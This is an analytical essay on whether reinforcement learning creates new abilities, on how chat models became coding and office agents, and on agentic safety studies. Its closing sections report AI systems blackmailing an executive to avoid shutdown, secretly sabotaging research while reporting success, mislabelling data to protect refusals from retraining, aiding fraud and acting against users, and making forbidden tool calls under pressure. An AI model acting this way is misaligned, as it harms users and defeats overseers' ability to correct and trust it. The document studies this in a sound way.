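*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce,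 while distillation can bring in new ones from a teacher model.

Later experiments support much of this. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the reinforcement-trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model. But when they forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell to 4.5%, so backtracking evidently helps only at the right moment.

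Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from making fewer mistakes on problems the earlier version could sometimes solve. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points. But all 20 started from models that could already reason at length, which probably left less for reinforcement learning to add.

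The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities comes from experiments that control what the model learned first. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the original model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models acquire new skills by combining old ones.

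A controlled experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) seems to support the opposite view. The researchers taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, working backwards, or using either method at random, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model that knew both methods learned which to use for each type of puzzle and reached at least 95% accuracy. The models that knew only one levelled off at about 50% to 60% and never developed the other. But the researchers also saw models get better at chaining many steps, which they count as improving an existing strategy. Yuan and colleagues would probably call that a new skill, so the dispute is partly about what counts as one.

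Whether a behaviour counts as new depends partly on how rare it must have been in the base model to count as absent. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that rewards for partial progress raised a behaviour from about 0.5% of attempts to nearly 50%, and presents this as learning something new. But at 0.5%, the base model would produce the behaviour at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time, so pass@256 would usually count it as an existing ability. Pass@k can also hide real gains. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), reinforcement learning enables a model to solve some problems it previously couldn't, but makes it lose the ability to solve others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even though the model has learned something.

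*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) helps reconcile the two sides. It reports that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough of the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from something the model occasionally does, but it can make a rare combination of steps common.

The difference matters most for agents, because their tasks take many steps. If a model has an even chance of choosing the right action at each of 20 steps, it will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. Such a model "can" do the task, but too rarely to be useful. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained over many turns stayed ahead of their base models however many attempts each had. Yue and colleagues had found otherwise for single answers, but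 suggested that multi-turn training might go further.

Training had not improved the model's individual actions. When Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situation, the trained model chose the better action only 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% in a navigation game. The base model also gave these actions fairly high probability. But the trained model was better at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong move in the navigation game, it succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model. With a tight limit on the number of turns, its overall advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

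Most of the evidence suggests that, on problems with a single answer, reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. But it can also produce an ability to do long tasks that the base model lacks in practice, built largely from steps the base model could already take.

### Functions of parts and functions of whole models

In the reasoning model, the backtracking signal helps to start a change of approach, which gives it a causal-role function it lacked in the base model. On selected-effect theories, it also has a new proper function if distillation kept it because of that contribution. This is plausible because a model gets a lower loss when it writes "Wait" where R1 did, but Ward and colleagues did not trace how training used the signal. Gould and Vrba would call the signal an exaptation, and would count any later parts of the network that training adjusted to respond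 to it as secondary adaptations.

A whole model can change its function while most of its parts keep theirs. The reinforcement-trained models that Venhoff and colleagues studied learned from a reward for correct answers instead of from next-token loss, yet they seem to rely mostly on operations their base models already had. Training can also change a model's parts without changing its objective. DeepSeek trained the distilled Llama model to predict the next token, as Meta had trained the base model, but on text from R1. Judged by its training objective alone, the distilled model is still a text predictor, even though training seems to have rebuilt some of its parts and DeepSeek meant it to solve problems.

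The reader who replied to Piper may be right that almost all the information in a fine-tuned model comes from the base model, but that does not determine what the whole system is for. A school built from the bricks of a demolished mill is not a mill, even though the bricks are the same. Showing that a reasoning model has a new function also does not show that its parts are new, and many of them may still do what they did when the model only predicted text.

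Llama-3.1-8B already contained a signal that could make the reasoning model trained from it backtrack, but the base model itself did not backtrack even when researchers amplified that signal. Testing the base model's behaviour would therefore not have revealed what the signal could do after further training.

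## Chat assistants turned into coding agents

Ward and colleagues compared two models that differ by a single round of training. Commercial products change in several ways at once. Companies alter the weights, the scaffold and what they advertise, and customers find uses nobody planned. Coding is a well-documented case. Within a few years, chat models that wrote snippets of code for people to copy gave way to agents that edit whole programs on their own, and some people then began using those agents for their tax returns.

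### Suggesting code

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described the earlier stage in Platformer's interview *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. When Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, coding products were code editors or extensions to them. At best, the company's model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, could do "fancy autocomplete" in these products, finishing a line that a programmer had begun. Chat assistants could write longer passages, but somebody still had to paste the code into the right file, run it and report any errors back to the assistant.

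Completing code and writing it on request were close to what training had prepared the models for. Finishing a half-written line is simply next-token prediction, and code is one kind of answer that people want from a chat assistant. Neither use required a redesign, and the person using the model took all the actions.

Cherny attributes the limits of these products to the model, which "was not very good yet". But an experiment published earlier in 2024 suggests that the products also limited what the models could do.

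### Adding a file editor and a terminal

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) enabled GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to work directly on a program. They tested it on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 software projects. Each problem is a real report of a bug or missing feature that developers later resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes tests it cannot see.

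The model's weights were the same in every set-up. In the simplest, a search program picked the files that best matched the report, and the model wrote its change in one go. In the others, the model worked in a loop like ReAct's, writing a thought and a command and then receiving the result. It used either an ordinary Linux terminal, where people type commands to a computer, or an interface that Yang and colleagues had designed for it.

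| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | All 2,294 problems | Subset of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one answer | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| Loop with an ordinary terminal | not tested | 11.00% |
| Loop with the SWE-agent interface | 12.47% | 18.00% |

The rise from 1.31% to 12.47% reflects every change outside the weights, including some that have little to do with agency. The retrieval set-up fails if the search program retrieves the wrong files, and it gives the model no second try. It also cost less, at an average of $0.13 for each problem solved, compared with $1.59 for the agent. Comparing the two loops is a fairer test of the interface, because both let the model act and see the results. The special interface still raised the score by seven percentage points.

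Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent on the idea that language models are a new kind of computer user, with different needs from people. Its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Its edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result, but if the change would introduce certain errors, a checking program discards it and asks the model to try again. SWE-agent shortens older results to one line each to save space in the model's input. When the researchers removed the edit command, the score on the SWE-bench Lite subset fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. Copying tools designed for people could also lower the score. With a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many editors do, the score was 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool. The model tended to go through every match until it had used up its budget.

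The researchers arrived at this design by watching the model fail on practice problems, changing the interface and searching over the remaining settings. Selection therefore acted on the scaffold. On a selected-effect theory, the edit command has the function of helping a language model change files, because Yang and colleagues kept it for doing that. GPT-4 Turbo, like PaLM in the ReAct experiments, gained no proper function from this process. The interface also worked with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose score on the full set rose from 3.79% to 10.46%.

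As with ReAct, the people at Princeton who built the agent meant it to act from the start, whatever OpenAI had intended for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI may well have expected somebody to connect the model to software of this kind.

### What replaced SWE-bench

Both these scores and the benchmark are now out of date. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by software engineers. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so the models had evidently seen this material in training.

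OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation, as it reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, the withdrawal came in July 2026, five months after the recommendation.

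A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, sets a higher standard. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks that the company, which makes coding agents, prepared with more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. An agent's change must pass hidden tests and meet criteria written by maintainers, which cover matters such as style and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro but only 29.3% on FrontierCode. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports further improvements in coding in a later version.

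None of these figures can be compared directly with the 12.47% from 2024, because the tasks differ. But current agents can clearly do work that GPT-4 Turbo was far from being able to do, and better scaffolds are only part of the reason.

### Training on repositories and tests

Developers can also change the weights, by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The tests that score a benchmark problem can supply the reward. In a simple version, training works like this:

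1. Developers take a repository as it was before a known fix and put it in a sealed-off computing environment, together with the report of the problem.
2. The model works on the problem through a scaffold. It searches, edits files and runs commands until it submits a change. The record of all this is one attempt.
3. A program runs two sets of tests on the changed code. One set failed before the real fix and should now pass. The other passed before and should still pass, which shows that the change has not broken anything else.
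4. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in successful attempts.

For the last step, many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in a survey of agents that reason. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. In the usual form, attempt *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* has the advantage

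$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

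$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

*ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Raising this ratio for successes and lowering it for failures increases the total. The clip removes any benefit from moving the ratio more than *ε* away from 1, which limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training. Developers include it to keep most of the old model's behaviour while they train the new behaviour.

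The model is rewarded only at the end, for the whole attempt. If an early search command led to the right file, that command becomes more likely, even though it fixed nothing by itself. Such training rewards outputs for their instrumental value, as Butlin's criterion for agency requires. The training material also changes from pairs of instructions and responses to records of states, actions and observations, according to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

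The method also explains why the scaffold had to come first. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of problems with retrieval alone. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success about 10% of the time. At the 12.47% it reached in SWE-agent, the figure would be about 66%. Both figures would be lower in practice because real problems vary in difficulty, but an interface that helps a model succeed more often still lets it learn from more problems.

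Training of this kind selects for passing tests, which is not quite the same as writing good software. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a problem whose tests require a function named `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. The auditors also found the opposite fault in SWE-Bench Pro, where some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. These are benchmarks, not training tasks, but if a developer trained a model on tests with the same faults, the training would penalize some good work and reward some bad work. The model's selected function would then differ from its design intent, much as training on human ratings can select for pleasing the raters when the developer wanted true answers.

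A developer who assembles repositories, tests and sealed environments clearly intends to produce a model that acts, and redesigns the weights for that purpose. Selected-effect theorists, Grzankowski and colleagues, and even intentionalists who count only the maker's intentions can all agree that such a model has acquired the function of carrying out coding tasks.

### How Claude Code began

Claude Code began as an experiment. Cherny told Platformer that early on Anthropic was not sure it wanted products at all. It thought any product should involve coding, because that would help the company build better coding models and study safety, but it had not decided what the product would be. Cherny wanted to learn how to connect programs to Claude, so he wrote a small one that ran in a terminal so that he wouldn't have to build a user interface.

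Early on, Cherny asked Claude what music was playing. The model wrote a short script in AppleScript, a language Cherny did not know, to query the music player. The same model, Sonnet 3.5, was completing lines of code in other companies' editors. Cherny uses the term "product overhang" for cases where a model can already do something but no product lets it do so. Over the following weeks the program spread from the people sitting near Cherny to much of the company, although many engineers dislike working in a terminal.

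By Cherny's account, Anthropic wanted a coding product before it had one, so the shift to coding agents wasn't purely accidental, though the product's form surprised everybody. In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny adds that the company builds "for the model six months from now". Some of the capability therefore existed before the product, but Anthropic was also planning for capabilities its models did not yet have.

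### From coding to office work

Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the announcement of a later product, says the company expected developers to use Claude Code for coding. They did, and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else". Cherny remembers somebody who installed a terminal just to do tax returns in it. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, an online summary of Cherny's remarks, lists people who used it to grow tomatoes, analyse genomes and recover corrupted wedding photographs. It also mentions a data scientist at Anthropic who worked out how to open a terminal to run database queries, and says the whole data science team was doing the same within a week.

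That week illustrates ICE theory. The data scientist found a plan for using the tool, saw that it worked and passed it on. Colleagues could then justifiably ascribe the new function to the program, even though nobody had changed it. On a selected-effect theory, the new use became a function only once it affected what Anthropic made or kept, which soon happened.

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, 2026). The user gives Claude access to a folder and a task, such as turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude makes a plan and works through it, with what Anthropic calls "much more agency" than in an ordinary conversation. Cowork is built on the same foundations as Claude Code. Anthropic replaced the terminal with a desktop app, let users choose which folders Claude can see, and added an initial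 set of skills for producing documents and presentations.

Anthropic also renamed the kit of software components that it offers to other programmers, from the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK. Its *Migration guide* explains that the new name reflects the kit's use for "AI agents beyond coding tasks". The kit still contains the harness that powers Claude Code, but it no longer loads Claude Code's standing instructions for coding unless a programmer asks for them.

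These accounts come from the company that sells the products, and "almost everything else" is not a measurement. A firm might also like to present a planned expansion as a response to popular demand. Yet the plan and the demand can both be real, because Anthropic deliberately follows its users. The online summary says Cherny regards "latent demand" as the most important principle in product design. It means looking at how people already misuse a product and building what they seem to want. Cherny cites Facebook Marketplace, which began after Facebook noticed that 40% of posts in its groups were about buying and selling. Applied to models, the principle is to look at what a model is trying to do instead of what its makers designed it to do. Anthropic released Cowork early for a similar reason, "because we want to learn what people use it for".

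So this time the use came before the builders' intention, but once there was a product to improve, their intentions guided its development again. The new role also brought new standards. Cherny once had Cowork book eight flights and five hotels, and it did so as intended, except that one room cost about $5,000 a night. Cherny told it to rebook. Choosing that room was a failure for an assistant that books travel, although nobody would judge a coding tool by its choice of hotels.

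More recently, the boundary between chat and agent has begun to disappear from the products. Anthropic explains on its *Claude Cowork* page that every conversation starts as a chat and that Claude draws on Cowork's abilities when a task needs them, so a person who opens what looks like a chat assistant may end up using an agent.

### How far the feather comparison goes

Coding agents developed in the same order as feathers in Gould and Vrba's account, where each new use came before selection reworked the feathers for it. GPT-4 Turbo in the SWE-agent interface was an exaptation, because the model did a new job with the weights it already had. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks is the secondary adaptation, like the enlargement of the arm feathers. Agents built for coding then turned out to be good for office work, which mostly consists of reading files, changing them and checking the result,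 much as feathers enlarged for catching insects turned out to be good for flying. Cowork's skills and permissions are further secondary adaptations, though Anthropic made these changes around the model and not necessarily to its weights.

The comparison also fails in some places. Natural selection could not enlarge feathers in anticipation of flight, whereas Anthropic builds for models that do not exist yet. An animal's descendants inherit the reworked feather and lose the old one, but Anthropic sells a chat assistant, a coding agent and an office agent at the same time, all built on Claude models. Picking one of these as such a model's real purpose would be arbitrary. Larson and colleagues wanted to reserve "exaptation" for deliberate changes of function, so Cowork would be their clearest example, but Gould and Vrba would mostly call it secondary adaptation.

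Step 1 of the argument from original design holds that the makers built the model to predict text. A chat assistant already casts doubt on this claim, because its makers wanted answers and used prediction to get them. Someone could still say that they built it to talk, not to act. SWE-agent is consistent with this weaker claim, because Yang and colleagues designed the agent without changing the model. Training on coding tasks refutes it, because the developer then adjusts the model's weights according to whether its actions succeed, so acting becomes part of what the makers built the model for. The model did begin as a base model, but that is a poor reason to ignore its later training.

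For these models, step 2 even counts against the conclusion it was meant to support. If the purpose an artifact is built for determines what it is, then a model built to act is an agent.

People used Claude Code for tasks other than coding, such as doing their tax returns in a terminal, before Anthropic had designed anything for those uses. This disproved the practical part of the claim that a model a company built for coding is only a coding tool. That claim would repeat the argument from original design with a later starting point.

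## Safety training given in chat and tested in agents

Claude Code turned out to be useful for office work that nobody had designed it for, but safety training may not carry over to new uses as easily. Developers train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who connects such an assistant to a payment system wants it to keep refusing them. However, the training selected refusals for how they read in a conversation, and making a payment is a different kind of output from a written refusal.

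An early experiment suggested that refusals in chat might not carry over to agents. Kumar and colleagues built a browser agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the same model had refused in chat, as Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) report in *Mind the GAP*. But people had rewritten the agent's prompts, so the comparison was not quite fair. Later studies match the requests in the two settings more carefully.

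### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request appears in three versions. The first is plain chat. The second gives the model tools, such as functions for making a wire transfer, retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. The third keeps the tools and adds the kind of pressure people use to get round a model's safeguards.

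The experiment stops once the model has written its call, so no money moves. A program then checks the call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. These rules seldom raise false alarms, flagging between 1.4% and 3.4% of each model's benign runs with tools.

The main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call when the model has tools:

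$$\Delta = \frac{|\{t \in T_R : \text{unsafe}(t)\}|}{|T_R|}$$

Here *T<sub>R</sub>* is the set of harmful request groups whose chat version the model refused, and unsafe(*t*) means that the model made a forbidden call in the matching version with tools. Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, refused the chat version of 75.3% of the 384 harmful groups, or about 289. With tools, it made a forbidden call in about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 51.9%.

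| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe with tools | Of those, unsafe with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Pressure made a clear difference only for Qwen and Mistral, so most of the gap was already there under ordinary prompting. Command R's low figure probably reflects inactivity more than caution. It called a tool for only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

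The published rates also show how well a refusal in chat predicts what a model will do with tools. Qwen made an unsafe call in 54.4% of all 384 groups, or about 209. It had refused about 150 of those requests in chat, which leaves 59 unsafe calls among the 95 requests it had not refused. Its unsafe rate was therefore 52% after a refusal and 62% without one, which makes its chat refusals a very poor guide to its tool use. The same calculation for Llama gives 23% and 48%, so its refusals were considerably more informative.

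Access to tools may not explain the whole gap, because the wording of the prompts also changes. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other versions name particular ones. When the standing instructions contained safety reminders instead of a neutral description of the model's role, divergence fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but was still 39% for Qwen, down from 63%.

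Gupta and colleagues also examined an internal signal associated with refusal in chat. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools, and in all five, unsafe calls were more likely when it was weaker. In four models, restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The signal seems to affect whether a model uses tools more than how safely it uses them.

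### Refusing in words after making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026 and analysed 17,420 runs, looking for those that contained both a refusal and a forbidden call. In 219 runs, a model made a forbidden call and then refused the request in its closing message, even though its standing instructions told it to check that the request was authorised and to explain why if it could not comply. All six models did this at least occasionally.

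How often a model that refused in words also made a forbidden call depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the safety instructions, the rates ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

The model may have decided on some of these refusals only after making a forbidden call. The scoring uses the message that comes after all the tool calls, so a model could fetch a file, read it and then decline to pass it on. In 167 of the 219 runs the model made exactly one forbidden call, which Cartagena and Teixeira consider hard to explain as exploration. But one call is enough for a model to open a record and then decide to refuse. A late refusal can still keep private data from the user if the call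 was a database query, but it comes too late if the call was a payment.

Cartagena and Teixeira also judge Claude rather harshly. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. They attribute this mainly to Claude's avoidance of tools, because it made no call in 74% of runs. When they counted only runs with at least one call, the share that avoided forbidden calls fell to between 11% and 24% for all six models. But a model that successfully refuses also makes no call, so excluding those runs excludes its successes. To separate caution from inactivity, researchers need to know how readily the model uses tools for legitimate requests.

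A scaffold can block a forbidden call regardless of what the model writes. In these tests, blocking reduced the private data in the models' replies but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

### When training on refusals carried over

These studies tested models as their developers released them. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, instead trained models to refuse in text and then checked whether their tool calls changed. They used seven small open models and a tool that fetches a web page. Before training, the models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of harmful requests, and they also wrote a refusal with about a third of those calls.

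The training set paired 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, and it contained no tool calls. The researchers then tested the models on 296 new harmful requests. Before training, Mistral-Nemo-12B called the tool for about 90% of these requests, and training lowered that rate by 61.5 percentage points. The rate fell by 54.8 points for Hermes-3 and 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. After training, all three models still called the tool for about 95% to 99% of benign requests.

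The results for the other four models were inconclusive. One made nearly a fifth fewer tool calls for benign requests, two stopped making such calls altogether, and one began producing repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues call the study a pilot because they used one training recipe and trained each model once. It still shows that refusal training in text can affect actions.

One plausible explanation is that a refusal and a tool call compete for the same place in the output. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so training that makes a refusal more likely at the start of a reply makes everything else, including a tool call, less likely there. This would also help explain why the same training stopped two models from using the tool at all.

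A model that makes few calls can still do harm. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests. But it often answered from what it had already learned, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful.

Developers can train safety on records of tool use as well as on text. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several methods for doing this. One trains an agent to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions.

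### The blackmail tests

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but in tests that Anthropic published in 2025, nobody asked the model to do harm. The model played Alex, an AI that handles email for a fictional company and has standing instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and replace it with a system that has a more global outlook. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair.

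The researchers deliberately ruled out gentler options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, and that the chief executive and the board could not be reached. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until the researchers added to its prompt.

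None of the 16 models misbehaved when nobody threatened to replace them and their goals did not conflict with the company's. Either a threat or a conflict alone was enough to produce some harmful behaviour, and direct orders against it often failed to prevent it.

One objection is that the models may only have been playing along, because the scenario reads like a thriller. Anthropic concedes that the set-up was artificial and knew of no such case in real use at the time. It also had Claude decide whether it was in a test before acting, and Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. This weakens the objection, but what a model says about its situation is not conclusive evidence of how it was treating the story.

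### Anthropic's explanation

Claude 4 was Anthropic's newest family of models when it ran these tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
2. Other parts of post-training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly.
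3. Safety training had gaps, and in situations it did not cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned from predicting text.

They now think the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

On this explanation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character might, probably drawing on science fiction. This resembles Andreas's account of language models, in which the model infers what kind of author or character it is writing for. It could be close to the truth to say that Claude was only predicting text in this test, but in a real company the email would still have been sent.

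Several results support the third explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had partly left behind the character that safety training had given it. Misbehaviour fell when researchers trained a base model on fiction about well-behaved AIs and left the later fine-tuning unchanged. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, describes a scaled-down run of post-training on a smaller model, in which misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect if the training helped a little but missed most of the problem.

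The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Better data reduces blackmail, but the original cause could still have been something else. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, which it should not have done if post-training were encouraging blackmail. However, they ran that experiment on tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so the result counts against the first explanation but hardly tests whether training for capabilities was to blame.

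### What reduced the misbehaviour

Kutasov and colleagues measured average misbehaviour across three scenarios, in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To reduce it, they first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which the model had declined to misbehave. Although the training scenarios closely matched the test, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

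The researchers then generated new responses with temporary instructions that encouraged Claude to consider its values. They removed the instructions before training, so Claude learned from the responses alone. In these responses, Claude explained why it would not take the harmful option. Training on the best set cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

The most surprising remedy was training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and Claude gives advice. These conversations involved no agents, yet three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that closely resembled the test.

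| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, where the model declines | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasoning about values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More scenarios with such reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chat advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

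The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

These results complicate the claim that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training lacked tools. If the missing tools had been the whole problem, three million tokens of chat should not have fixed it. The more important gap was probably in the content of the conversations. A model that has mostly practised turning down bad requests has had little practice at weighing a goal against a rule when nobody has asked for anything bad. The format seems to matter too, though less. Adding tool definitions and more varied standing instructions to chat-based training improved behaviour by a small but significant amount,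 even though the tools were no use for the task.

In a separate experiment, training on text that resembles ordinary documents also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The text was a large set of stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution. Giving the model different text to predict makes sense as a remedy if the problem came from what it learned by predicting text.

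According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test. The result is weaker evidence of how Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 behave elsewhere, because Anthropic had trained both on very similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pre-training finished before the test became public.

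### Failures that remain

By the summer of 2026 the blackmail test was no longer a good way to find problems in Claude. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new ones by placing models from several companies in simulated jobs. They describe four kinds of failure:

- **Covert sabotage.** An agent that objected to a research project secretly altered it and reported success. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times without telling the team. Of the 11 other models tested, only one interfered secretly, and it did so once.
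- **Help with fraud.** A founder closing a company asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
- **False labels.** Claude models had to label whether another model had followed its instructions, and some gave the wrong answer when they expected the right one to train away a refusal they approved of. Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4% of cases, but in only 3.3% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence.
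- **Coaching people.** Agents encouraged human colleagues to disclose confidential information.

The fraud case resembles the refusal studies because the harmful request is presented as routine office work. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a spreadsheet but refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved it. In another, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. A chat assistant that disapproves of a request can do little more than decline, but an agent can also act against the user. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules both call for the agent to decline instead.

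Lack of practice with tools cannot explain the false labels, because each label was a single reply that involved no tools. The models reasoned about ethics and then overrode their instructions. Lynch and colleagues did not test whether training that teaches ethical reasoning caused this behavior, and they chose the examples from subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as surveillance and the welfare of AI systems.

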